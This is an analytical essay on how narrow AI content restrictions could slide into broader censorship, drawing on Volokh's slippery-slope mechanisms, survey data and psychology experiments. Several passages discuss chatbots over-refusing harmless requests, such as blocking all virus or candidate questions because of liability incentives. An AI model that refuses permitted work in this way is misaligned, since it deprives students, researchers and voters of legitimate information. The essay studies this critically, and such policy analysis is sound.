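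The system lowers all four costs. The companies have already built the software that intercepts and stores requests, the logs show who asked for what, the agency has staff who know how to handle reports, and the law already lets officials receive them. The classifier carries over least well. A program trained to spot questions about pathogens can't recognise an extremist leaflet, so someone would have to label new examples and retrain it, though that would cost much less than starting from nothing. Ball and Hackemann's worry about ready-made tools for censorship is largely a cost-lowering argument, so it has the same weak point as the camera vote, which is that somebody must want B at the lower price.

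In a democracy with open political competition, 60% support for screening political requests seems unlikely, at least if the bill describes it that way. Voters who agree that nobody should build a biological weapon still disagree about which leaflets are extremist, and each party would expect the other to run the system eventually. Support for a bill against "terrorist propaganda" would probably be much higher, because that wording doesn't specify whose leaflets it covers.

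A company or an agency, however, can extend a system without a public vote. Suppose officials value political screening at 3 units, while building a system from scratch would cost 10 and extending an existing one would cost 1. They won't build the system for politics alone, but they will extend it once it exists. Officials who value political screening at less than 1 won't extend it either. Officials who value it at more than 10 would have built the system anyway, so for them A doesn't make B more likely, though it might bring B sooner. China's government seems to belong to this last group. Cost-lowering adds risk only where the people in charge value political screening enough to extend a system but not enough to build one.

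### Rules that people evade

When people can easily get around a restriction, that becomes a reason for a stricter one. Volokh once missed a slope of this kind. In 2001 he published a newspaper article supporting cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. The car's owner could escape the ticket by showing that someone else had been driving. Some readers pointed out that drivers might hide their faces with floppy hats or large sunglasses. If enough of them did, there would be pressure to fine the owner whoever was driving. Many people would have thought that unfair before the cameras went up, but some might accept it to stop others from getting away with an offence. Volokh doesn't mind fining owners, but he says he could have warned readers who do, and suggested a clause in the camera law ruling it out. Such a clause wouldn't bind later legislatures, but it might influence them.

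His worked example is about marijuana, with 0 as legal sale, A as a ban that the police enforce lightly and B as a ban with intrusive searches and strict penalties. The swing voters are the 20% who think a ban is slightly unwise but a law that everyone ignores is much worse. A proposal to go straight to the harsh ban gets 50%, short of the 55% it needs. The mild ban gets 60%. Once it is in force, the harsh ban also gets 60%, because the swing voters would rather enforce the law properly than watch people flout it, and they outnumber the 10% who liked the mild ban best and now vote against the harsh one. Going back to legal sale gets only 50%. In an alternative set of figures, a swing group of only 2% of voters is enough to tip the result.

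William Howard Taft, the former president who became chief justice, is an example of this attitude. He opposed Prohibition before the United States adopted it because he thought a national ban on alcohol would be nearly impossible to enforce. Afterwards he upheld harsh enforcement measures, including warrantless wiretaps. Volokh suggests several reasons for this reaction. People resent those who break a law and get away with it. A ban drives out the most law-abiding sellers, so voters have less sympathy for those who remain. Politicians find it easier to ask for tougher enforcement than to admit that the law was a mistake.

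This slope is hard to see in advance because B may not be on anyone's agenda when A passes. In the marijuana example, a debate about the mild ban alone would seem to split 70% to 30% in favor, since many supporters would expect people to obey it. The harsh ban comes up only after people disobey the mild one.

In AI, people can most obviously evade a restriction by using open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computer and retrain it to stop refusing requests. If a law obliges companies that run chatbots to refuse help with weapons, people who want that help can turn to open-weight models, and legislators may then propose limits on publishing weights. These limits would be much broader than the original law, because the same weights also serve every lawful use of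 the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, so any control has to apply at some other point.

Masnick (2026), in *open weights*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, reports that the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models in July 2026. The reason was apparently not that people were evading content rules. Masnick compares the arguments for the restriction to those for banning TikTok, which were about national security and China. This episode is therefore poor evidence for the enforcement mechanism, but it does suggest that several different motives could lead to the same B. Commentators are also working out how a licensing system for weights should operate. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach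 to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

The mechanism fails if few people evade the rule, if the evasion does little harm, or if voters respond to evasion by giving up on the law, as many Americans eventually did when open defiance of Prohibition led them to favour repeal. Legislators can also deal with the problem when they draft A. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater 2026) observes that AI bills often assume that one company makes a product and controls what happens to it afterwards, which isn't how open-source software works. In California, open-source developers pointed this out to legislators and won changes to several proposals. Changes like these make it clear from the start that A isn't meant to reach open models, but they may also leave the gap that someone later proposes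 to close.

### "Why them and not us?"

Some people dislike a compromise because it treats similar groups differently. Volokh illustrates this with school vouchers that parents can use at private secular schools but not at religious ones. Using the same percentages as in his marijuana example, he supposes that vouchers for all private schools get 50% support if someone proposes them directly, and 60% once the secular-only programme exists. The extra support comes from voters who would prefer no vouchers at all but think that leaving out religious schools is worse than including them. These voters recognise that secular and religious schools are different but don't think the difference justifies the exclusion.

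The same thing can happen with speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Censorship Envy* uses its title as a term for a common reaction, wanting a ban of one's own after other people succeed in banning speech they hate. In 2008 a Christian woman in England began a private prosecution of an art gallery over a statue of Christ with an erection. She told a newspaper that she didn't think the gallery would insult Muslims like that, "so why Christians?" English courts apparently rejected her case.

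American courts have also mostly rejected such arguments, though sometimes only on appeal. In 2000 Indianapolis passed an ordinance barring unaccompanied children from violent video games in arcades, and the mayor called it a natural extension of existing limits on pornography. A federal trial judge agreed, reasoning that it would be odd if a state could stop a boy from buying a magazine with pictures of topless women but had to let him practise being a sniper at the arcade without his parents' permission. An appeals court reversed the decision the next year. Volokh, who cites the case, concedes that some people who make the equality argument would have wanted the new restriction anyway. They use the older restriction only as a comparison, so it makes the new one more likely only if the comparison persuades other people.

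Suppose that, after complaints, an AI company stops its chatbot from writing jokes about one religion. Believers in a second religion then ask for the same protection. If the company agrees, a third group will find it easier to ask, and the model may end up refusing to say anything unflattering about any religion. The company could also treat everyone equally by lifting the first block, the remedy that the educational site PolicyEd presents in its account of censorship envy. That is probably harder, because the believers who already have protection would notice its loss at once, while each user who misses a joke loses little. The voucher example has the same imbalance. Once the secular-only programme exists, a proposal to abolish it gets 40%, and a proposal to extend it gets 60%.

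The Oversight Board found that Claude would write a pamphlet against King Charles III but not against Thailand's king. Anthropic could remove this inequality by having Claude write both pamphlets or neither. Either change would make the treatment equal, so the result depends on who is pressing the company and what they want.

Judges can also push a legislature towards a broader rule. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on picketing outside homes that made an exception for labour disputes, and in 1988 it upheld a ban with no such exception. A legislature that wanted to keep most picketers away from people's homes therefore had to ban all of them or none. Volokh describes the judges as having a multi-peaked preference, because they accept either no ban or a complete ban but reject a partial one. Courts are much less likely to accept a complete ban on political argument in general, so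 this route to B probably applies to few AI restrictions.

Restrictions that target danger hardly trigger this mechanism. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, no religion or party gains a protection that others lack. Rules about insulting or hateful content do single out groups to protect, so they are much more likely to lead other groups to ask for the same protection. If the company or legislature refuses, no broader restriction follows, but A has still done some harm. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that people who already resented the offensive speech will then resent the unequal treatment too. In the decision rule, this added resentment counts as a harm of A itself.

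### Lines that cost too much to draw

Some distinctions are clear enough in principle but hard to apply. Someone has to examine each case and will sometimes get it wrong, and many of the decisions will look arbitrary to outsiders. The people in charge may then decide that a simpler, broader rule is better, even though they never objected to the narrow one in principle.

Volokh describes an American city attorney who, after a sexual harassment complaint, ordered the removal of an Impressionist painting of a partly naked woman. Harassment law punishes displays of pornography, and the attorney reasoned that "a naked woman is a naked woman". In Volokh's second example, a university took down a print of Goya's *Naked Maja* and gave a court decision about workplace pornography as one of its reasons. Neither institution needed to believe that its picture was pornographic, because removing it was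 simpler than defending the distinction between art and pornography.

The difficulty of drawing lines can also lead judges to allow more speech. In 1973 the Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because judges found the test for obscenity hard to apply. In 1948 the Court extended the protection for political speech to entertainment, largely because it thought the line between the two was too elusive.

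Whether a restriction widens or narrows depends on which mistakes hurt the decision-maker more. American judges applying the First Amendment treat a wrongly banned magazine as a serious error. An AI company has different incentives. If its model helps one person make a weapon, the company faces terrible publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, but if the model wrongly turns away a thousand biology students, most of them will just be annoyed. Refusing all questions about viruses is also cheaper than sorting them, which takes expert reviewers and repeated testing. A company could handle elections the same way, telling its model to decline every question about candidates rather than deciding which ones have a neutral answer. Users would then lose a good deal of political information even if nobody at the company wanted political censorship.

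This mechanism gets weaker as judging individual questions gets easier. If a better classifier can reliably tell a vaccine question from a weapons question, the company has less reason to refuse both. Competition also helps if students annoyed by refusals can switch to another chatbot. Neither helps much when the law heavily penalizes harmful answers but not needless refusals, because then even a company that judges questions accurately will refuse anything close to the line.

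### Who is left to object

The last mechanism changes who has influence. Volokh's example starts with a population in which half the people own guns. 80% of owners oppose a complete ban on handguns and 75% of non-owners support one, so overall support is 47.5%. The legislature then requires expensive safety training for new buyers. Existing owners may not object, since it doesn't affect them. But fewer people buy guns, some owners die or move away, and after some years only 40% of the population own one. If opinion within each group stays the same, support for the ban is now 8 points from owners and 45 from non-owners, or 53%. That would still fall short of the 55% in the camera vote, so even a large shift in the population may not be enough.

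A restriction can also create a group that benefits from extending it. Volokh notes that people who work for an enforcement agency tend to favour a broader version of the law they enforce. If a government required every chatbot to have a screening system, the companies that sold the systems and the officials who supervised them would have reason to want more subjects screened. Small developers who couldn't afford the systems might close, and legislators would then hear from fewer people with reason to oppose the next requirement.

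Restrictions on speech can weaken opponents more directly, because opponents need speech to campaign. Massachusetts once barred companies from spending money to influence certain ballot measures, a law the Supreme Court struck down in 1978. Volokh thinks it was probably meant to make companies easier to tax. A ban on AI-made campaign advertisements might unintentionally have a similar effect if small campaigns rely on AI because they can't afford a production company.

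A mild ban may also embarrass the people best placed to argue against a stricter one. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought marijuana helped creativity, but he used a pseudonym for his essay in favour of legalising it. If a law treated anyone who used an unfiltered model as a suspect, novelists and security researchers with good reasons to use one might hesitate to say so in public.

This process takes time and can work in reverse. Volokh notes that gun registration might energise gun-rights groups and make them better at fighting further controls. The same could happen with AI, where opponents of broad limits are already organised. Slater reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in the summer of 2026 defending open-weight models and asking for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. A rule that merely annoyed the signatories would probably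 make the next one harder to pass. A broader restriction is more likely to follow a rule that slowly drives the smaller organisations out of business while the largest can afford to comply and have less reason to complain.

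## How can one restriction change minds about the next?

The mechanisms described so far work even if every voter's opinion stays fixed. A restriction can also change opinions, so that people who once rejected a broader one come to accept it. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total gun ban, counted on this effect. He argued that a ban on assault weapons would do little about crime but would "desensitize the public" to further steps. Volokh, who quotes him, asks why people wouldn't just accept each step until they reach the level they wanted all along, and then stop.

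### Taking the law as evidence

Volokh's main answer is the "is-ought heuristic", the habit of treating a law's existence as evidence that the reasons behind it are sound. Someone who knows nothing about peyote may reason that Congress probably consulted experts before banning it, so it is probably dangerous. This is sensible for a busy person who thinks Congress is right more often than not.

The habit can also settle questions that nobody has examined. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed the police to collect, without a warrant, the phone numbers a person dials. In 2001 Congress debated a similar power to track the email addresses people write to and the web pages they visit. Both sides mostly argued about whether this was like collecting phone numbers. Few asked whether collecting phone numbers had been a good idea, though the Court had ruled only that it was constitutional.

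Judges can also rely on earlier laws when they decide a new question. When Vermont's supreme court ruled in 1999 that same-sex couples must have the benefits of marriage, it relied partly on the legislature's earlier laws on gay adoption, discrimination and hate crimes. Some people had called it "arrant nonsense" to predict that a hate crime law would lead towards gay marriage. Volokh concedes that the court might have reached the same result without those laws.

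People also judge a policy by what happens after it, and they can give it too much credit. Suppose companies make their chatbots refuse questions about dangerous pathogens, and no chatbot-assisted attack follows. Supporters will say the rule worked, although such attacks might have been very rare anyway. The harms are harder to see, because they are small and spread among students and researchers who never find out what the answer would have been. Volokh suggests that opponents of the next restriction insist on a sound method of evaluating the first one while it is still under negotiation, when they have some power to get it.

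None of this is yet a reason to oppose a good A. If A is right, it does no harm for people to conclude that it is. The critic has to show that people will conclude something broader.

### Two reasons for the same rule

Volokh gives the example of red-light cameras. One person may conclude from them that the government is allowed to photograph drivers who are breaking traffic laws, while another may conclude that it is allowed to record everything people do in public. Both principles justify red-light cameras, but only the broader one also justifies cameras on every street to deter crime.

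The sponsors of a law can't fully control what lesson people draw from it, because people forget the debates while the law is still in force. Even a written explanation may be forgotten. In the phone-number case, one of the Court's three reasons was that callers know the company keeps records, since they see their long-distance calls on the monthly bill. That reason doesn't apply to web browsing, and it had largely dropped out of the argument by the time Congress debated internet tracking.

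Several restrictions together can change minds more than a single one can. Copyright doesn't cover facts or ideas, and the right of publicity (a person's control over commercial use of their name or image) doesn't usually cover news or fiction. Volokh thinks people who see several such laws remember the principle they share, that the government may let someone own a piece of expression, and forget the limits, which differ from law to law.

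The words "harm" and "safety" could have the same effect on AI rules. Suppose a company's chatbot refuses to help anyone build a weapon that could kill thousands of people. If the company calls this rule "no help with mass-casualty weapons", the natural justification is that nobody should get the means of mass killing from a chatbot, which is no reason to block a political pamphlet. If the company puts the same refusals under a policy of "no harmful content", the natural justification is that a chatbot shouldn't produce harmful things. Someone who wants the pamphlet blocked then only has to argue that it is harmful, and people can say that about almost any political text. "Safety" is just as broad, since it can mean preventing a nerve-agent attack or sparing a reader distress.

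As the company adds rules on suicide, sexual images and fraud, each rule has its own limits, but they share a label. This claim concerns a narrow rule with a broad name, not a rule that is too broad from the start.

### Moving the boundary of a category

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) tested part of this process in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, using two experiments with 60 Cardiff psychology students in each. In the first, students rated from 0 to 10 how convincing they found four slippery-slope arguments, on topics including identity cards and whether to stop delivering mail to houses with vicious dogs. The researchers varied how likely the feared outcome looked and how bad it was. Students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was likelier and when it was worse, as the decision rule recommends.

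The second experiment tested whether accepting one case can make people more willing to accept the next. Students read about a Finnish scheme that protects land with an "unusually high number" of large animal species. They learned that officials had accepted sites with 259 and 224 species and turned down sites with 149 and 114. One more accepted site had either 218 species or 194, depending on the group. The students then classified a new site with 179. Eleven of 15 students said the new site qualified when the extra site had 194 species, and none of 15 did when it had 218. Two other groups read an argument that protecting the extra site would lead to protecting the new one. They rated it more convincing when the extra site had 194 species than when it had 218 (4.0 against 2.6 on average).

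This pattern would appear if people put the boundary halfway between the lowest accepted case and the highest rejected one. With 218 and 149, the boundary is 183.5, so 179 is rejected. With 194 and 149, it is 171.5, so 179 is accepted. Accepting 179 would move the boundary down to 164, so a site with 165 would then be accepted too, and so on. But the boundary would never fall below 149, because that case was clearly rejected.

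*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011), a follow-up, helped to explain why people find a slope more convincing when its two ends are similar, by showing that they are also more likely to put those ends in the same category. These students had no stake in Finnish land, and their rule was too vague to apply without examples, so their boundary was unusually easy to move. A reviewer who has to decide which biology questions are "dangerous" is in a fairly similar position. It is much harder to see how accepted weapons cases could move a boundary towards political pamphlets, because the two don't lie on one scale unless the company has created one by asking reviewers to score everything for "harm".

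### When clear cases become rare

A restriction may also widen because it succeeds. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some of the students. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The same happened when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid people to keep their standard constant. When blue dots became more common, people applied the word "blue" more narrowly.

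The effect extended beyond colour. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to see neutral ones as threatening. In the last of the seven studies, people played members of a research ethics board and judged 240 proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Staff who review a chatbot's answers could drift in the same way. Once the model stops producing blatant abuse, the worst answer they see in a day may be a rude joke, and they may start marking rude jokes as abuse without anyone deciding to change the policy. Platforms' definitions of hate speech are an obvious place to look for this drift.

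Later work narrows the finding a good deal. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analyzed results from 51 people. Levari's result appeared again when people got no feedback. When the computer told them after each dot whether they had been right, the effect reversed, and they became more reluctant to call a dot blue. The researchers think people without feedback notice that they are saying "no" a lot and compensate, while people with feedback notice when they have wrongly called a dot blue. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, the effect also reversed with feedback. Without feedback, the category widened only for people who had not already done the task with feedback.

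*How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found that the category widened only weakly without feedback, a change that was not statistically significant, and narrowed with feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of experiments in which people search a scene for a target, found that rarity generally makes people stricter about what counts as a target, especially when they get feedback.

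Evidence from social judgments is mixed too. A 2022 study found that young women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to judge ambiguous bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, could not reproduce this in 2024 with 201 women. It attributed the failure to the design, which showed people very few of the ambiguous bodies. Albrecht and Spektor note in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that researchers have found the effect for women's bodies but not for men's, so it may depend on what people have already learned from their culture.

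How much feedback content reviewers get probably depends on the subject. A biologist can often tell a reviewer that a blocked answer was harmless, but nobody can settle in the same way whether a joke is hateful. Users whom a chatbot wrongly refuses also seldom tell the company. So this mechanism is more likely to widen rules on offensive speech than rules on weapons.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), a study of real comments, is consistent with this. People who had seen toxic content online had about 22 per cent lower odds of rating a new comment toxic, perhaps because they were comparing it with something worse. People who had been targets had 48 per cent higher odds. Both comparisons are between different people, so they can't show whether anyone's standard changed over time.

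Software may not drift by itself. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare, and it leaned towards the common category, the opposite of what Levari's participants did. This result may not apply to commercial safeguard classifiers, which are far larger. Even if a classifier didn't drift by itself, a company that retrained it on labels from drifting reviewers would build their drift into it.

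### Small steps and winning sides

People may also let a broad restriction through without being persuaded. Volokh imagines a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which are rare. Most people don't own one and have more important things to do than study the question, so they ignore the proposal or go along with the experts who support it. Anyone who fights it looks like an extremist. Journalists also lose interest, since the sixth step in a series isn't very newsworthy. In Stockton, California, a mayor who supported an assault-rifle ban said openly that it had to go "one step at a time".

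A company could add a topic to its chatbot's blocked list every few months with little opposition, because each addition would bother few users. Volokh concedes that a series of small changes can sometimes provoke more opposition in total than one big change, so this mechanism depends on whether people keep track of the additions.

Each restriction also changes which options look moderate. In one experiment that Volokh describes, half of the people choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one preferred the mid-priced model. When the researchers added an expensive third model, people preferred the mid-priced one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Likewise, restriction B is the extreme choice before anyone adopts restriction A, but afterwards it may be the middle option between A and something stricter.

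A win can also make the winning side look stronger, which Volokh calls political momentum. Legislators don't know how much opposing a movement will hurt them politically, so they guess from its record. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Charles Schumer said that it had broken the gun lobby's "stranglehold" on Congress, and supporters began planning further measures, though perhaps no legislator had changed their mind about guns. Momentum can favour either side. New York's repeal of its state prohibition law in 1923, for example, greatly encouraged opponents of Prohibition elsewhere. Volokh suggests pairing the first restriction with a concession to the other side, so that neither looks like the winner. For instance, a law that made chatbots refuse weapons requests could also bar officials from pressing companies to remove lawful opinions.

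### Do the conditions hold for AI?

Volokh expects the is-ought heuristic to be strongest when people have weak opinions, are pragmatic rather than ideological, trust the rule-maker, and think the subject calls for expertise. He calls these conjectures unproven, and they all assume that people use the law to fill gaps in their own knowledge.

Trust is the condition least well met for AI, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. It also found that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This low confidence weakens the mechanism but doesn't rule it out, because someone who doubts a regulator's competence may still assume that whatever it bans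 is dangerous.

Opinions about AI in general are not weak either. In the Pew survey, 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 16 per cent weren't sure. But about half of adults didn't use chatbots, so many people have probably never thought about which requests a chatbot should refuse.

A restriction is probably more likely to change minds about the next one when its subject is technical. Few voters can judge which questions about viruses are dangerous, so they are likely to accept an existing rule and its extension to neighbouring parts of biology. Most voters already have views about religious jokes and political pamphlets and don't rely on a regulator for them. On this account, opinion is more likely to slide from weapons rules towards over-restriction of legitimate science than towards political censorship.

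Many people may need no persuading, however. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators* describes a survey of 33 countries by The Future of Free Speech, Mchangama's think tank. In every country, less than half the public supported letting AI produce content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, and support for deepfakes of politicians never exceeded 38 per cent. Both organisations campaign against such limits, and people who dislike a kind of content may not want a law against it. Still, where most people already want B, an earlier restriction can change few minds, so it adds little risk by this route.

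People seem to distinguish between kinds of limit. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed Germans and Americans, found that support was strongest for making AI accurate, reliable and safe, and weakened as goals depended more on values. Americans supported every type of moderation more than Germans did. Preventing harm was also popular, but the survey defined it as preventing "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content", so the results can't separate respondents who had only bomb instructions in mind from those who were thinking of insults. A politician could cite the same support for restricting either one.

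### Backlash

A restriction can also make a broader one less likely, for example by preventing the event that would provoke it. Volokh notes that blocking a modest measure may enrage a public that thinks something must be done. Suppose that without a rule on weapons requests there is a 10 per cent chance of a chatbot-assisted attack, and a 40 per cent chance that legislators would respond to an attack with sweeping controls on what AI may say. The chance of sweeping controls by this route is 4 per cent. If the rule cuts the chance of an attack to 4 per cent, the chance of sweeping controls falls to 1.6 per cent. Even if the rule also adds one percentage point by making people more comfortable with restrictions, the total is 2.6 per cent, which is still lower than without the rule.

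A restriction can also annoy people and turn them against the next one. Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61. Pew didn't test why, but the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that period, and people may be judging regulation by who is in charge of it. A content rule from either party's administration could then make the other party's voters more suspicious of the next one. In a May 2025 FIRE poll, 69 per cent of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials.

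The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many of them would probably turn against a second rule only if the first had visibly gone wrong. Outright refusals of harmless requests are the most likely cause of such a change, because users notice them and can post them online. When a model quietly leaves out the contentious part of an answer, most users see nothing to complain about, so a company that restricts content this way is less likely to face a backlash.

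## How can we tell whether the first restriction caused the second?

The mechanisms described so far explain how A could lead to B, but whether A did lead to B in a particular case depends on what would have happened without A, which nobody can observe directly. Volokh ends his 2003 article with a case that looks like proof of a slippery slope. In 1993 the vice chairwoman of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, said there was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places, and that the commission's main concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. In 2000 the same commission banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns.

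The critics' fear came true, but that doesn't show that the concern over cigarette machines helped bring it about. Governments across the United States were restricting smoking in those years. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, count 40 states that limited smoking in government buildings between 1975 and 2000, and 32 that limited it in restaurants. Princeton might have banned smoking in taverns even if it had never considered the machines.

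### Why the order of events isn't enough

One event can produce both restrictions. After a terrorist attack, a government might ban bomb manuals within weeks and extremist opinions a year later, and the attack may have caused both bans. *Terrorism and internet censorship* (2020) reports that in democracies, increases in terrorism predict surges in online censorship, measured partly from internet companies' transparency reports. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2025), in *Much Ado about Nothing?*, studied whether counter-terrorism laws reduce civil liberties, as critics often claim. They found that the attacks drove governments' responses and that the new laws had no robust effect of their own. They counted laws without measuring how harsh each one was, so a few severe laws could still have reduced civil liberties.

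An election or a change of owner can have the same effect. Someone who buys a social network because he dislikes political argument may ban insults in his first month and political advertisements in his second. The first ban may not have made the second any more likely.

Sometimes an outside event falls between the two restrictions. The Cato Institute says that European leaders' demands "only escalated" after internet companies made an agreement on hate speech with the EU and set up a shared database of banned material. But the escalation it describes, in which Theresa May and Emmanuel Macron threatened platforms with steep fines, came just after the 2017 terrorist attacks in London, which are an obvious alternative explanation. Both may have contributed, since the leaders could accuse the companies of breaking their earlier promises.

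The second restriction might also have happened without the first. For The Future of Free Speech's *The Free Speech Recession Hits Home* (2023), national experts identified legal developments affecting speech in 22 open democracies from 2015 to 2022. Reason (2024), an American libertarian magazine, quotes the report's finding that in every year except 2015, most of these developments limited expression. The experts chose which developments to include, and the count gives minor and sweeping rules equal weight. Still, a narrow speech rule passed in one of these countries in 2016 would have had a good chance of being followed by a broader one within six years, whether or not it contributed. *Internet censorship in liberal democracies* (Busch, Theiner and Breindl, 2017) describes blocking as the usual policy where content rules are hard to enforce, for example on child abuse images, copyright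 and gambling. A country that blocks one of these and later another may only be following other democracies.

The problem is worse because people remember the cases that ended in B. The subjects Volokh suggests for historical study all grew, including the American income tax, whose top rate was 2% in the 1890s and 91% in the 1950s. That rate has since fallen a long way, so the lesson depends on where the account stops. Volokh recognizes the gap and suggests also studying cases where a slope seemed plausible but no slippage followed.

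### Twenty narrow rules

Suppose that 20 places adopt a narrow rule, such as a ban on AI-made weapons instructions, and that within five years 8 of them widen it into a ban on "dangerous" political material. Suppose also that 5 of 20 comparable places without the narrow rule adopt the broad ban in the same period. The probability of the broad ban is 0.40 with the narrow rule and 0.25 without it, so the added risk is 0.15. An article about only the eight cases would be frightening, but it would omit the comparison needed to estimate that added risk.

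If the rule has a net benefit of 10 and the harm is 50, it is worth having at an added risk of 0.15 but not at 0.40.

Even the 0.15 gap is uncertain. If the narrow rule made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, about one time in four. With 200 places in each group and the same proportions, that would happen only about one time in a thousand, but there have probably never been 200 comparable AI rules of any kind.

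The word "comparable" also hides a difficulty. Places that adopt a narrow rule may be the ones whose governments already wanted a broad one. The same totals could break down like this:

| | With the narrow rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Government already wanted the broad ban | 7 of 14 adopted it | 3 of 6 adopted it |
| Government did not | 1 of 6 adopted it | 2 of 14 adopted it |
| **All places** | **8 of 20** | **5 of 20** |

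Among governments that wanted the broad ban, half adopted it whether or not they had the narrow rule. Among the others, the rate was about 0.17 with the narrow rule and 0.14 without it. Comparing similar governments removes nearly all of the added risk, because most of the 0.15 was due to the kind of government that passes narrow rules.

The figure of 0.15 could also be too low. If the places without the narrow rule were copying the places with it, the rule also helped to cause some of the five broad bans in the places without it. Such copying is common. Shipan and Volden found that, for a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour with a smoking restriction raised the odds that the state would adopt a similar law in any given year by 59%.

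The five-year limit also matters. If 12 places in each group had the broad ban after ten years, the narrow rule would have made the ban come sooner but no more likely in the end. People would still have been harmed by living under censorship for longer, but less than by a ban that would otherwise never have come.

### Five tests for a real case

Most real cases have to be judged one at a time, not in groups of twenty. There may be only one country, one filter and a few documents, so the evidence has to come from the details of the case, and five questions help in examining them.

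1. Did B reuse A's tools, staff or legal wording? If officials ran the second ban through the first ban's software, A probably made B cheaper, though a government that wanted B badly enough would have paid for new software. The absence of reuse rules out very little, since A may have changed opinions instead.

2. Did the people who adopted B cite A? Politicians will cite any precedent that helps, so a speech is weak evidence. It is much better to find someone who opposed B before A, supported it afterwards and gave A as the reason, preferably in a memo or in minutes that she didn't expect the public to read.

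3. Did comparable places or companies without A also reach B? If they did, at about the same time, B was probably coming anyway. This is the only one of the five questions that bears directly on the probability of B without A.

4. Did anyone later withdraw A? A withdrawal shows that people could still reverse the first step. If B arrives even so, it didn't need A to be in force, though A may already have left behind a trained staff or a changed public.

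5. How many first steps went no further? The answer gives the probability of B once A is in place, and it corrects for the habit of remembering only the cases that slid. Finding them takes work, because a rule that stays narrow seldom makes the news.

Cases that pass the first two tests but fail the third are common and easy to misread. Suppose a government uses an old filter to enforce a new ban, and its ministers cite the old law. A neighboring country that had neither the filter nor the law passes the same ban at about the same time. The old law shaped how the first government censored, but that government would probably have passed the ban without it.

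Some people would add a sixth test, whether anyone made a free and reasoned decision between A and B. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument to defend 15 regulatory objectives for AI, including risk assessments and documentation. It concedes that "regulatory and liability creep are real phenomena", but argues that any later, stricter rules would depend on people acting on evidence. This is a form of the reply that people can always stop later. It doesn't settle whether the first rules make stricter ones more likely, because regulators might never have had the evidence without the documentation.

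### What researchers can measure

Volokh wrote in 2003 that his analysis "cries out for empirical research", but that such research is hard because it is often unclear whether the second step would have happened even if opponents had blocked the first. Two kinds of study design can help.

One way to tell is to trace the decision through its documents, which is the careful version of the second test. Wright and Breindl's *Internet filtering trends in liberal democracies* uses the arguments made for and against internet blocking in France and Germany to explain how each debate turned out. This method can show how one restriction led to another, but two countries are too few to estimate how likely that is.

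Researchers can also compare places over time by measuring the change in a place that adopted a rule and subtracting the change over the same period in places that didn't. If an outcome falls from 10 to 7 where the rule applies and from 10 to 9 elsewhere, the estimated effect is a fall of 2. The method assumes that without the rule, the outcome would have changed by the same amount in all the places. Researchers check this by seeing whether the places followed similar trends before the rule.

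Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2025), in *Censorship in Democracy*, used this design to study the European Union's ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, which took effect on 2 March 2022. They collected 677,780 tweets by 146,633 users inside and outside the EU and had a language model classify each tweet as pro-Russian, neutral or anti-Russian. The two groups had followed similar trends before the ban. Afterwards, the number of pro-Russian tweets per user per active day fell by 10.9 per cent in the EU relative to elsewhere.

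The study measured how the ban affected tweets, not whether it led to further bans. A researcher could use the same design to count later restrictions, but the EU imposed the ban on all its members in one decision, so the sample would be close to a single case instead of 146,633 users. The researchers also ran a survey experiment in which they told half of 900 people in the EU about the ban. That half rated the EU about 11 per cent lower on free speech and media independence. The result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it came from people who called themselves centrists. If it holds up, it suggests that at least some people respond to a ban with distrust rather than getting used to it.

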